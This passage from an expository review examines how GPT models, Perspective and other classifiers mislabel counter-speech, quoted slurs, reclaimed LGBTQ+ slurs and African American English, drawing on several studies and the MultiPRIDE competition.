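Part of the reason may be that models flag any text about certain groups more readily. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged 14.2% of the replies about Jews and 0.4% of those about migrants, but it also caught 98.1% of the hateful statements about Jews and only 53.6% of those about migrants. A lower threshold for flagging text about Jews would produce both differences. Differing thresholds can't explain everything, though, because the same model caught 96.0% of the hateful statements about disabled people while wrongly flagging only 4.0% of the replies.

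GPT-4 wrongly flagged 28.6% of the replies to hate that contained quotation marks and 7.2% of those that didn't, even though quotation marks are the standard sign that a writer is repeating someone else's words. These percentages are consistent with 2 errors in 7 replies and 6 in 83, so they are weak evidence, and the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The pattern was clearer in the replies to misinformation, where the rates were 25.0% and 9.8%.

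Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people who quote word for word tend to quote harsher language, because quotation marks let them distance themselves from it. A writer who paraphrases the bus story might say that two men "shouted something homophobic", which leaves out the slur. The paper doesn't conclude that the marks themselves cause the model's errors. If its explanation is right, the model responds to the harsher words and gives too little weight to the marks.

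GPT-4 classified replies to misinformation more accurately when they were blunt. The replies it passed were more likely to contain words such as "fake", "lying" and "misleading", while those it flagged were more likely to contain "please", "vaccine" and "gene". A patient explanation of how a vaccine works uses most of the same words as the false claim it corrects. Gligorić and colleagues analyzed word use only for misinformation, but if hate speech is similar, GPT-4 is more likely to flag polite counter-speech than blunt counter-speech.

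### Explaining the distinction in the prompt

The rules of large platforms already allow counter-speech. In 2023, TikTok exempted "non-harassing counter speech" from its ban on retaliation, and Facebook advised publishers on how to word counter-speech so that the site wouldn't misclassify it as hate. That advice relies on people who object to abuse to adjust their wording. Gligorić and colleagues tried changing the classifier's instructions instead.

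They tested three additions to the prompt for the second task. The first was a handful of labelled examples, some hateful and some objecting to hate. The second was a rule that a text is not hateful if it only mentions hateful language to debunk it. The third combined the rule with the examples and had the model reason "step by step" about whether the language was used or mentioned before choosing a label. The results are for GPT-4.

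| Prompt | Counter-speech flagged as hate | Counter-speech flagged as misinformation | Relative loss of correct flags, hate | Relative loss of correct flags, misinformation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 8.89% | 10.21% | – | – |
| With examples | 5.02% | 5.28% | 1.5% | 6.4% |
| With the rule | 5.41% | 7.33% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| With both, and reasoning | 1.55% | 4.18% | 3.0% | 2.6% |

The full prompt cut false positives on hate speech from 8.89% to 1.55%, while the true positive rate fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. This suggests that confusion about mention causes some of the false positives, and it is better evidence than the overlap between errors because only the prompt changed. But the full prompt also gave the model examples and room to reason, and either might have improved its answers for other reasons. The rule alone removed about 39% of the false positives.

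The numbers are again small. The reported changes are consistent with wrongly flagged replies falling from 23 to 4 and correctly flagged statements falling from 67 to 65. The first drop is hard to attribute to chance, but two lost statements are too few to estimate the loss of correct flags reliably.

Even if the percentages are exact, whether the new prompt is better depends on the website. It wrongly flags about 7 fewer of every 100 pieces of counter-speech, but misses between 2 and 3 more of every 100 hateful comments. So on a forum with more than about three hateful comments for each piece of counter-speech, it would miss more additional hateful comments than it would save pieces of counter-speech. The owner might still prefer it if they think silencing a victim's defender is worse than leaving up one more insult among many.

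With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the full prompt cut false positives on misinformation by 73%, but it also cut correct flags by 27%, a much larger loss than in the other cases. A weaker model may apply the new rule too broadly and fail to flag texts that only look like mentions.

The test also leaves out the cases that make such a rule risky, because every hateful text in it was a use and every mention was counter-speech. It includes nothing like the man who quotes his grandfather's warning about f-words and adds "Wise man", or the colleague who reminds Dan every morning of what Ray called him. A model that passed every text containing a quotation might do well on these pairs but miss that kind of abuse. The rule limits the exemption to debunking, which should help, and Gligorić and colleagues themselves warn that harmful content could spread by taking the form of counter-speech.

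Read strictly, however, the rule doesn't protect harmless mentions that don't debunk anything, such as the bus victim's comment or an explanation that the f-word once meant a bundle of sticks. The experiment contained no comments like these.

### Newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so their error rates are outdated. The evidence on later models is encouraging but has its own problems.

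Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, built a test on misogyny in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English written in the Latin alphabet. It has 163 pairs of similar sentences with opposite labels, and in 72 of the pairs both sentences contain the same slur. A system gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly, so a system that flags every slur scores zero on those 72.

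They wrote new sentences because an existing set of 500 Hinglish comments couldn't be used to test whether a classifier handles harmless uses of slurs. Somebody had replaced the offensive words in that set with placeholders, and a placeholder appeared in every misogynistic comment and in no harmless one. A rule that looked only for placeholders therefore got a perfect score.

The best of five simple classifiers got about 82% of the 72 pairs with slurs right. It flagged none of the counter-speech, and its only errors were 14 misogynistic sentences that it missed. A recent large language model made no errors on these pairs or the rest of the test. Yadav and Bhardwaj call this an "author-model ceiling". If that means the model helped write the test, its perfect score is not independent evidence.

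Some of the labels are also doubtful. In the pair that Yadav and Bhardwaj use as their main example, the sentence labelled harmless translates as "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong," and the one labelled misogynistic translates as "She was called [slur]." The second sentence is a report that passes Wilson's "that word" test ("She was called that word") and could easily come from a friend of the woman. To get a perfect score on this pair, a system must flag the equivalent of the bus victim's story. Some of the 14 "missed" sentences may therefore have been harmless reports that the classifier was right not to flag.

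In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026) looked for counter-speech in hateful Reddit communities. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 on labels from GPT-4o and used it to sort comments into hate speech, counter-speech and everything else. They stated in the prompt that counter-speech may be hostile or contain insults. They ran the model five times on each comment and accepted a label if at least four runs agreed on it.

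Hickey and colleagues checked replies that the model had labelled counter-speech in this way and found that 81% were. Smaller models trained for the same task scored 26% and 34% in an earlier, smaller check. So a fairly recent model can often recognise counter-speech among hateful comments if the prompt offers it as an option. But the researchers set up the model to avoid wrongly labelling replies as counter-speech, and the 81% doesn't measure how much counter-speech it missed or mislabelled as hate.

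### How people do on the same task

Gligorić and colleagues did not test human annotators, so their study can't show whether GPT-4 is better or worse than the people whose labels it might replace. They cite earlier research in which people also had trouble telling whether a commenter was mentioning a fact or stating an opinion.

People can label quoted abuse and counter-speech accurately in good conditions. Röttger and colleagues trained ten annotators and had five of them check each HateCheck sentence. Agreement was almost perfect (kappa = 0.93), and at least four of the five chose the intended label for 99.4% of the sentences. The annotators evidently had little difficulty with the counter-speech sentence "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful."

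Annotators agreed less on real comments. Three annotators sorted Reddit comments and replies for Hickey and colleagues, using the same three categories as the model, and reached a kappa of only 0.52. The annotators of the Wikipedia comments and the football tweet had even less guidance, and some of them labelled objections to abuse as abuse.

The wording of the question may account for some of these errors. Gligorić and colleagues give a typical example, which asks whether a text contains "rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful, or unreasonable language". The bus victim's story does, because it contains the f-word. Without a separate label for reported speech, an annotator can't record that the victim was only reporting what others called him.

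### Rare in a corpus and still badly handled

If classifiers often flag quoted abuse, they should also rate counter-speech as more toxic than it is. Hickey and colleagues checked for this in a study of what happened when newcomers to 104 hateful Reddit communities received replies to a hateful first comment. Newcomers who received counter-speech were slightly less likely to keep posting in other threads in those communities, which is a reason to care whether software hides counter-speech.

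Hickey and colleagues also measured how toxic the replies were, using Perspective API. Counter-speech was less toxic than hate speech, but it scored 88% higher than replies in the same communities that were neither. They knew the findings of Gligorić and her co-authors and suspected that quoted slurs might be responsible. They removed block quotes (passages that Reddit sets apart from the rest of a comment), replaced common slurs with the word "person" and scored the counter-speech again. The average score barely changed, and they concluded that mentions of hate speech are probably too rare to distort it much.

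The counter-speech in their published examples makes this easy to believe. One reply is "ok incel", and another begins "You're a dipshit." Both replies oppose hate, but they are also rude and insulting, which makes them toxic by Perspective's definition.

The check left in place some mentions, namely quotations within a sentence (with or without quotation marks), paraphrases of hateful claims, and slurs missing from the list. People in these communities do quote within sentences. One reply in the examples repeats a newcomer's words in ordinary quotation marks and adds "Show us!!!" A more thorough check might have found a larger effect, though probably not one large enough to explain a difference of 88%.

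This result is compatible with very high error rates on quotations. Suppose a forum has 1,000 pieces of counter-speech, and 30 of them quote a slur. The classifier gives the 30 an average toxicity score of 0.80 and the other 970 an average of 0.30. (All these numbers are invented.) The overall average is

0.97 × 0.30 + 0.03 × 0.80 = 0.315

If researchers take out the quoted slurs and the 30 comments drop to 0.30 like the rest, the average falls from 0.315 to 0.30, a change nobody would notice on a bar chart. Yet a website that hides everything above 0.7 might have hidden nearly all 30 comments, including the bus victim's if his was among them. The forum's average doesn't show whether an individual comment like his would be hidden.

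The same arithmetic explains how quotations could make up 17% of the Wikipedia errors in 2018 without being common on Wikipedia. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 harmless comments, 100 quote abuse. A classifier wrongly flags 20 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, or 1%. Quotations are then 1% of the harmless comments but 20 of the 119 false positives, or about 17%. The overall false positive rate is only 1.2%, which makes it hard to see that the rate for people who quote abuse is 20%.

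How rare mentions are also depends on how the data is collected. Datasets built by searching for slurs, such as the one by Kurrek and colleagues, contain far more mentions than a random sample of a forum would, so mistakes about mentions affect far more of the gold labels.

It is hard to find enough quoted abuse in a random sample of comments. If 1% of comments quote abuse, researchers have to read about 10,000 to find 100 examples, and even 100 is too few to measure an error rate precisely. This helps explain why so much of the evidence comes from sentences written for tests.

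## Reclaimed slurs and how they are labelled

An exemption for quoted slurs would not cover a gay man who writes "Happy Pride, f-words, I love you all." He is using the word to address his friends, who welcome it, rather than quoting or discussing it.

Reclaimed slurs differ in how freely outsiders may use them. "Queer" was once mainly an insult, and universities now offer courses in queer studies. Many Black speakers use the n-word among themselves, but few people think white speakers may use it.

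An annotator has to decide what distinguishes a greeting that uses a reclaimed slur from an attack that uses the same word. Philosophers disagree about whether the difference lies in the speaker's attitude, the speaker's membership in the targeted group, or the word's meaning.

### Four accounts of reclamation

*Slurs and appropriation* (Bianchi, 2014) explains a reclaimed slur as an echo, an idea from relevance theory, which is about how listeners work out what a speaker means. A speaker echoes someone when he repeats a thought he attributes to them to show what he thinks of it. If the forecast promised sunshine and it is pouring, someone who says "Lovely weather" echoes the forecast to mock it. A gay man who reclaims the f-word echoes people who say it with contempt, and he makes it obvious that he rejects their contempt.

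Cepollaro (2017), in *When evaluation changes*, also applies the idea of echo to "thick terms", words that describe something and evaluate it at once. For example, someone who recommends a cabaret because it is "gloriously lewd" could be echoing the people who disapprove of it. That counts in favour of Bianchi's account, since it explains reclaimed slurs by something that speakers do with other words too.

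Anderson and Lepore think that slurs are simply prohibited words, and they explain reclamation as an exemption from the prohibition. On their account, the word keeps its meaning, but members of the targeted group may say it. This explains why the gay man is allowed to use the greeting, but not why he would want to, or why his friends hear affection in it.

Jeshion thinks that reclamation gives a slur a new meaning alongside the old one. Jusińska (2021), in *Slur Reclamation*, calls this the polysemy view, since a polysemous word has several related meanings, like the "mouth" of a person or a river. Jeshion distinguishes two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, people use the word publicly to show pride in their group, and outsiders may eventually use it respectfully too, as with "queer". In insular reclamation, people keep the word among themselves to express closeness in the face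 of shared hostility, as with the n-word.

The philosopher Katherine Ritchie argues that a reclaimed slur, like "we", refers to a group that includes the speaker. On this account, a straight person can't use the f-slur in its reclaimed sense, just as a Dane can't truthfully say "we Swedes".

Some of these accounts are compatible. Jusińska compares the histories of "queer" and the n-word and argues for combining Bianchi's and Jeshion's views, so that the word's meaning changes and echoic uses help to change it. A few speakers might first repeat the insult ironically and rely on their friends to notice the irony. If enough people do so for long enough, the friendly sense becomes an ordinary meaning that listeners no longer have to infer. This is plausible, and it implies that annotators of different ages or from different places may honestly disagree about a word because they met it at different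 stages of this change.

### An insult, a straight friend and a stranger

The accounts differ on three cases. In the first, two gay men fall out and one tells the other, "Nobody wants you here, f-word," and means it. In the second, a straight woman sends the Pride greeting to her gay friends. In the third, someone posts the same greeting from a profile with no name or photo.

| Account | Gay man's insult | Straight friend's greeting | Stranger's greeting |
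|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi: echo | Derogatory, since he shares the contempt | Reclaimed if her friends recognise the echo | Depends on whether readers can see that the author rejects the contempt |
| Anderson and Lepore: exemption | Permitted | Prohibited, unless the exemption covers friends | Depends on who the author is |
| Jeshion: new meaning | Derogatory, since he uses the old meaning | Acceptable for a pride word, not for an insular one | Readers have to guess which meaning the author intends |
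| Ritchie: "us" | Derogatory, since he uses the old meaning | Not reclaimed, since she isn't one of "us" | Depends on who the author is |

The insult is the hardest case for Anderson and Lepore's account to explain. If gay men are exempt from the prohibition, the man breaks no rule by saying the f-word, yet he plainly demeans the other man with it. "Nobody wants you here" is contemptuous without any slur, as Anderson and Lepore could reply, but the slur makes it worse, and their account doesn't explain why. An annotation guideline that exempted all in-group authors would have the same weakness.

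Bianchi's account seems to admit too many outsiders. If echoing a homophobe is enough for a reclaimed use, a straight woman can do it as well as a gay man can. The natural reply is that she will find it harder to make her attitude obvious, because her listeners have less reason to take it for granted. This predicts that close friends will get away with a slur more often than acquaintances, which seems right. Ritchie's account is stricter and implies that the woman fails to use the reclaimed sense even if all her friends laugh.

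Jeshion has to explain why outsiders can't use a reclaimed slur's new meaning, as anyone can with other words. In *Call me by my name*, Bianchi (2024) argues that reclaimed slurs help their targets build a positive identity and mark the boundaries of the group. This suggests one reason, since a word that everyone used affectionately wouldn't mark a boundary.

Annotators usually face cases like the stranger's greeting, because they rarely know who wrote a comment. Bianchi's account is the most useful to them here, since it lets them use the rest of the comment as evidence. "Happy Pride" and "I love you all" suggest, but don't prove, that the author rejects the contempt the slur expresses. On Anderson and Lepore's account, the annotator first has to find out whether the author is gay.

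Reclaimed slurs may also have bad effects. Petrova (2026), in *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds*, reports on psychological studies in which reclaimed homophobic slurs desensitised some heterosexual listeners. If that finding holds up, a group might have a reason to keep such words private, but an effect on bystanders doesn't make the use of a word derogatory.

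### Why a rule about quotation doesn't help

A speaker who echoes a slur to reclaim it is still using the word, though Bianchi's account can make this sound like quotation, because the speaker repeats other people's word and disowns their attitude. The sarcastic "Lovely weather" is a remark about the rain, not the phrase itself. Likewise, the man who posts the greeting is addressing his friends with the f-word, which is why the greeting fails Wilson's test.

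A guideline or prompt that exempts only mentions will therefore leave reclaimed slurs flagged. The Pride greeting uses the f-word rather than mentioning it, and it doesn't debunk anything, so the rule that Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 wouldn't exempt it.

An exemption for in-group speakers, in turn, wouldn't cover a straight colleague who reports that "Ray called Dan an f-word," although her report insults nobody. A website that wants to leave both comments up needs a separate rule for each. The words around a slur often show that the writer is quoting it, but to recognise a reclaimed slur, a moderator usually also needs to know something about the author and the people he is talking to.

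### The same post by two authors

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) had annotators judge the same posts twice, imagining a different author each time, to measure how much a post's author affected their judgments.

The QueerReclaimLex collection began with 3 million tweets from about 3,000 people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. The researchers picked tweets that Detoxify rated as highly toxic although the slur in them did not seem derogatory. They replaced the slur with a blank, which gave them 109 templates, such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another [slur] coworker". They then filled the blanks with each of eight words in turn, including "queer", the f-word and the t-word (the slur for transgender people that is also short for a car's transmission).

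Six transgender and non-binary annotators, recruited through the organisation Queer in AI, judged the resulting posts, with two annotators for each post. They marked each post as harmful, harmless or uncertain, once assuming that its author belonged to the group the slur targets and once assuming that the author did not. They marked 15.5% of the posts as harmful when they assumed an in-group author and 82.4% when they assumed an out-group author.

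So for about two thirds of the posts, the correct label depended on who wrote them. A classifier given only the text of such a post will mislabel it for one of the two authors.

The definition of harm probably accounts for part of this gap. Dorn and colleagues gave the annotators eleven criteria, and nine of them, such as using a slur pejoratively or attacking a minority, apply only to out-group authors. Under this definition, an in-group author's post is harmful only if it makes somebody reasonably afraid of injury or defends an oppressive system. Read literally, that would mean a gay man's post telling another gay man that nobody wants him here is not harmful. The annotators don't seem to have read the definition quite so literally, because they were more likely to mark an in-group post as harmful when its author applied the slur to other people.

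The collection also includes slurs that are not reclaimed. In one template the author recalls that a homeless man "called me a [slur] today", which is a mention by Wilson's test and much like the bus victim's story. The author's identity should matter less for such posts. Consistent with this, annotators were less likely to find an out-group author's post harmful if it quoted a slur, recalled an incident, discussed the word or objected to abuse, though they also marked more of those posts as uncertain.

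Filling every template with every slur lets Dorn and colleagues compare the slurs in identical sentences, but it also produces some sentences that hardly anybody would write, because people reclaim some of these words much more than others.

### Telling a model who the author is

Dorn and colleagues then tested five systems on these posts. Two were the toxicity classifiers Detoxify and Perspective, which take no instructions. The other three were the language models GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. Each language model got the annotators' definition of harm and returned a score between 0 and 1.

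The models received three versions of the prompt. The first didn't identify the author. The second stated whether the author was an in-group member. The third also included four worked examples, each with an author, a post, a score and the reasoning behind it. The results below are for in-group authors, and the annotators' answers are the gold labels.

| Model | Precision, author not identified | Recall, author not identified | Precision, identity and examples | Recall, identity and examples |
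|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 18% | 97% | 31% | 90% |
| LLaMA 2 | 19% | 90% | 40% | 78% |
| Mistral | 24% | 65% | 32% | 28% |

The annotators considered 15.5% of in-group posts harmful, so a program that flagged every post would have a precision of about 15.5%. GPT-3.5's precision was only slightly higher when it wasn't given the author's identity. Its precision and recall imply that it then flagged roughly 80% of the harmless posts, compared with about 37% when it was given the identity and examples. For LLaMA 2, the share fell from about 70% to 21%.

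Stating only that the author was an in-group member helped much less than giving the examples. GPT-3.5's F1 score on in-group posts rose only to 0.39 with the author's identity, compared with 0.47 with the examples. LLaMA 2 scored 0.30 with the identity and 0.53 with the examples. The models apparently needed examples of what to infer from the author's identity.

The examples also made some models miss more harmful posts. For out-group authors, GPT-3.5 caught 80% of harmful posts when the prompt stated the author's identity, but only 53% when it added the examples. GPT-3.5 seems to have become less likely to flag posts as harmful, whoever wrote them. LLaMA 2 caught about 80% with either prompt. With the examples, Mistral missed nearly three quarters of the harmful posts by in-group authors.

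Dorn and colleagues report the worst scores on 464 posts whose wording suggests an in-group author, such as "some of us". No model's F1 exceeded 0.24 on these posts, and they conclude that the models don't use such clues. That may be too harsh, because the recall figures suggest that only 15 of the posts were harmful, and with so few, even a moderate number of false alarms makes precision, and therefore F1, low. When the prompt didn't identify the author, GPT-3.5 seems to have flagged around 60% of the harmless posts in this subset. That rate is very bad, but it is lower than the 80% for in-group posts overall, so the model may have used some of the clues.

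The models' scores also depended heavily on the particular slur used. The choice of slur explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' answers, but at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores when the prompt gave no information about the author. All three models gave their highest scores to the f-word and two slurs for transgender people. The choice of slur had less effect on the models' scores as the prompt included more context.

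The templates come from tweets that Detoxify had already rated as toxic, so these figures overstate how often Detoxify, and probably similar classifiers, would flag reclaimed slurs in general. The three language models date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates don't describe current models, though the annotators' answers don't go out of date in the same way.

### MultiPRIDE

Templates are useful for controlled comparisons, but they can't show how well a system recognises reclaimed slurs in ordinary posts. For that purpose, *Hate Speech Detection and Reclaimed Language* (Zsisku, Zubiaga and Dubossarsky, 2024) introduces the Reclaimed Hate Speech Dataset, the first hate speech dataset devoted to reclaimed slurs. The paper's subtitle gives its aims as reducing false positives and "compounded discrimination". For example, a gay man who has been insulted with the f-word suffers again if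 a website deletes his own friendly use of it.

Their English posts became part of MultiPRIDE, a competition in which 19 teams built systems to recognise reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in Italian, Spanish and English. For *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) collected 4,983 posts from 2020 to 2022. They recruited 165 native speakers to label the posts, and tried to balance them by gender and by whether they were LGBTQ+. Five people read each post and answered yes or no to whether its LGBTQ+ terms "are used in a reclaimed way". The majority answer became the gold label, and 714 posts (14%) were labelled as reclaimed.

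| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Labelled reclaimed | 346 (19%) | 221 (15%) | 147 (9%) |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Best macro F1 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| F1 of the same system on reclaimed posts | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.35 |

The English alpha of 0.16 is very low. Suppose, for illustration, that annotators labelled 20% of posts as reclaimed. When one English annotator called a post reclaimed, a second would agree about 32% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. With the Italian alpha of 0.60, the second would agree about 68% of the time. Author biographies may have helped the Italian and Spanish annotators work out who was speaking, but the English posts came without them.

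A system's score on the English posts is therefore hard to interpret. If the annotators hardly agree on what counts as reclaimed, a system may lose points for an answer that many of them would have given.

Macro F1 also overstates how well the systems recognise reclaimed slurs, because it averages the score for the rare reclaimed posts with the score for the other posts, which are easy to classify. In English, a program that never recognised a reclaimed slur would score about 0.48. The winning system, which combined Claude 4.5 Haiku with a database of reclaimed terms, scored 0.64. Its precision and recall correspond to finding 22 of the 59 reclaimed posts in the test set and wrongly labelling 45 others as reclaimed.

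Few teams built their systems around large language models, and most of those that did used small ones, so the competition shows little about the best current models. For example, *I2C At MultiPRIDE* (Vázquez-Ramos, Mata-Vázquez and Pachón-Álvarez, 2026) fine-tuned a model with only half a billion parameters, which scored 0.49 in English, about the same as the program that never finds anything.

MultiPRIDE's "not reclaimed" class includes non-abusive posts as well as hateful ones. One Italian tweet in it argues that trans people are human beings and not an ideology. An English post, which is counter-speech, asks whether someone really sees no problem with "calling other people" the f-word. A website that used a MultiPRIDE system to decide which slurs to remove would remove this objection along with the abuse.

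### Shortcuts in the words

The Italian scores are less impressive than they look because some words strongly predict whether a post is reclaimed. In the test set, every post with "forcio" (a scrambled spelling of the Italian f-word) or one of its variants is reclaimed. The usual masculine spelling appears in 43 reclaimed posts and 105 others. "Trans" appears in 5 reclaimed posts and 451 others.

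"Trans" is also not normally a slur, so there is usually nothing to reclaim, yet it appears in well over half of the Italian test posts. A rule that labelled every post without the word "trans" as reclaimed would find 134 of the 139 reclaimed posts and wrongly include 135 others. Its macro F1 would be about 0.76, close to the best Spanish score of 0.78, even though it uses no information about speakers, attitudes or slurs.

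The success of a very simple system confirms that individual words are strong predictors of the label in Italian. Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza (2026), in *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE*, trained a logistic regression, the kind of classifier Davidson and colleagues used in 2017. Its features were words, pairs of words and fragments of words, with more weight on those that are common in a post but rare elsewhere. It came second in Italian with a macro F1 of 0.896, 0.002 behind the winner.

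A system that relies on such patterns could be useful as long as people keep using the words in the same way. "Forcio" may well be a good sign of an in-group author, but if hostile users adopted the spelling, the system would have no other evidence to use. It would also miss the many reclaimed slurs that people spell normally.

The way Ferrando and colleagues chose the posts may have created further shortcuts. They first searched for LGBTQ+ terms, including slurs, then favoured posts with words that suggest pride or community, such as "pride", "rainbow", "rights" and "fight", and their translations. This was a sensible way to find a rare kind of speech, but they acknowledge that a system may learn to rely on these words rather than on how the author uses the slur.

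In Jeshion's terms, the search favours pride reclamation over insular reclamation. It finds someone who posts the f-word under a rainbow flag in June more easily than two friends who call each other the f-word while discussing dinner. Some everyday uses got into the data, including an Italian tweet in which a user asks which "forcio" intern picks the music for a television show. The filter evidently wasn't strict, but nobody knows how many such posts it removed.

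Even successful pride reclamation is hard to label. MultiPRIDE's *Introduction to the Task* defines reclamation broadly enough to include former slurs that have acquired "new, empowering, or neutral meanings". "Queer" is the textbook example, yet only 5 of the 247 Spanish test posts containing it are labelled reclaimed. The annotators may have stopped thinking of "queer" as a slur, especially in Spanish, which borrowed it from English. If so, they were judging whether the person was taking back an insult, which is a reasonable test but differs from the published definition.

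### The post about car transmissions

Ferrando and colleagues illustrate the reclaimed class in English with a post whose author says he uses the t-word all the time, but only when he works on his cars. He adds that transgender people and drag queens are "too fabulous to have their descriptions abbreviated".

The author mentions the t-word to explain how he uses it. He uses it to mean a transmission, the same harmless homonym that made up much of the dataset by Kurrek and colleagues, and he declines to apply it to people. This would not be reclamation under any of the four accounts. He doesn't echo anyone's contempt or claim an in-group exemption, the "new meaning" he gives the word is a car part, and he doesn't use it to refer to "us".

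The annotators probably noticed that the post was friendly to transgender people and contained a slur. They could only answer "yes" or "no", and "yes" may have seemed kinder. The gold label is still wrong, and a system trained on it learns to mistake a friendly tone for reclamation.

Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026), in *Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, reprint the post as a representative example of the data, with the same label. To filter out labelling errors, their system trains a simple classifier on the data and discards posts whose labels the classifier rates as unlikely. This can remove isolated errors. But if annotators regularly label friendly mentions as reclaimed, the classifier will learn to do the same, and those posts will stay in the data.

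The car post doesn't seem to be an isolated mistake. Crescenzi and colleagues examined 20 Italian tweets that their system had misclassified and found that five quoted homophobic slurs to criticise, parody or comment on them. They present these five as reclaimed uses that the system failed to recognise, which would mean that the annotators had counted quotations as reclamation. Yet the English post objecting to "calling other people" the f-word is labelled "not reclaimed". With only two labels to choose from, annotators have no consistent way to label a sympathetic mention.

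Mentioning a slur doesn't make a post sympathetic either. Crescenzi and colleagues discuss a tweet whose author tells LGBT people they think with their backsides and adds in brackets that one isn't allowed to say "f-words". The slur passes Wilson's "that word" test, but the tweet is an attack, and its author seems to enjoy sneaking the word in. "Not reclaimed" is the correct label here, but the English objection has the same label even though its author takes the opposite side.

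### Guessing who the author is

Whether a slur is reclaimed may depend on the speaker, so MultiPRIDE ran a second contest for Italian and Spanish in which systems could also use the author's Twitter biography. Scores fell in 15 of the 24 cases where Ferrando and colleagues could compare the two versions, although they had expected scores to improve. The largest gain was about 0.03 and the largest drop was about 0.15.

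The teams with the biggest drops blamed the biographies. Many contained only generic text such as "Music lover" or "Madrid", which diluted the useful clues in the tweet. One small model also handled emojis poorly, and these are more common in biographies. Most systems attached the biography to the tweet without indicating its purpose to the model.

In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 to label whether each tweet's author seemed to belong to the LGBTQ+ community or stand in solidarity with it, based on the tweet and the author's biography. They trained a model on those labels and combined it with another for detecting reclaimed slurs. On their development data, the combined system averaged a macro F1 of 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a simpler system without this model. Neither difference was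 statistically significant.

Group membership also doesn't always mean reclamation. DeepSeek classified about 40% of the authors as affiliated with the community, but only 19% of the Italian posts and 15% of the Spanish ones were reclaimed. Tedeschini and Fasulo point out that a gay author may be describing himself neutrally or criticising his own community. They also acknowledge the privacy risk of having software guess people's sexuality, and used the guesses only for training.

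These results are compatible with those of Dorn and colleagues, who told their annotators and models outright which group the author belonged to, whereas a biography only hints at it. People are also poor at inferring group membership from such hints. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) compared volunteers' labels for sentences containing queer slang with those of the project's main annotator. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.66 on whether a sentence was harmful but only 0.22 on whether its author belonged to the group in question.

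Sometimes a user's biography gives no sign of whether they belong to the group a slur targets. In one Spanish tweet labelled reclaimed, a man says he woke up today more of a "[slur]" than ever, using a slur for gay men. His biography gives only his profession, architect, and his home town in Colombia.

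## African American English and the labels it receives

A post's grammar and spelling may suggest something about its author, even without a biography. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Many but not all Black Americans speak it, as do some people who aren't Black. Annotators and classifiers label tweets in AAE offensive more often than other tweets, and some of the AAE tweets they label this way insult nobody.

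*Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (Harris, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of the grammar of African American English (AAE). "He be working out" means he works out regularly, so it would be a mistake in AAE to say it of someone on his first visit to a gym. "They walking too fast" leaves out "are". "I been knowing that" means the speaker has known it for a long time. The annotation instructions in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) list several more features, such as leaving the "-s" off a verb after "he" or "she".

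### Estimating dialect from a tweet

Tweets aren't labeled by dialect, so researchers have to estimate it. Most of the studies below use a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) introduced in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They started with geotagged tweets from 2013. For each tweet, they looked up the census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people, and the shares of its residents who were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. They averaged these shares over all of an author's tweets. After filtering, they had 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million people.

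The model learns four lists of word probabilities, one for each group, and assigns every word in a tweet to one of the lists. It considers how typical the word is of each list, and how much the rest of the tweet and the author's neighbourhoods favour that list. The second consideration is a fraction:

(other words in the tweet assigned to the list + 10 × the group's share of the neighbourhoods) / (other words in the tweet + 10)

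The neighbourhoods therefore count as much as ten extra words. Suppose an author tweets from places that are 20% Black, and the model has assigned all ten other words of his tweet to the African American list. The fraction is (10 + 2) / 20, or 0.6, so the model can recognise AAE from a mostly white area. It can also classify a tweet from a mostly Black area as not AAE.

Blodgett and colleagues checked their model's results against what linguists know about AAE. The habitual "be" was about 12 times as common in tweets by users the model linked to African American language as in tweets by users it linked to white language. "Gon" for the future, as in "she gon be single", was 14 times as common. The model also linked 30 of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", to African American language.

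Those checks show that the model identifies AAE across large sets of tweets, but it can be wrong about a particular tweet or author. Blodgett and colleagues call the census figures a "rough proxy". The model also processes words one at a time, so it can't distinguish the "be" in "I be tripping" from the "be" in "I'll be there". Harris and her co-authors add that people who aren't Black sometimes imitate AAE online, often badly.

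Altered spellings of swear words, such as "bxtch", are among the words the model links most strongly with African American neighbourhoods. This is a more serious problem for toxicity research because swearing can raise a tweet's AAE estimate. Some association between AAE and offensive labels is therefore likely even if annotators ignore dialect.

### Two datasets and the classifiers trained on them

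Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, applied this model to the Davidson dataset, which contains the football tweet, and to the Founta dataset of about 100,000 tweets. They calculated the correlation between a tweet's estimated probability of being in AAE and each label. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.)

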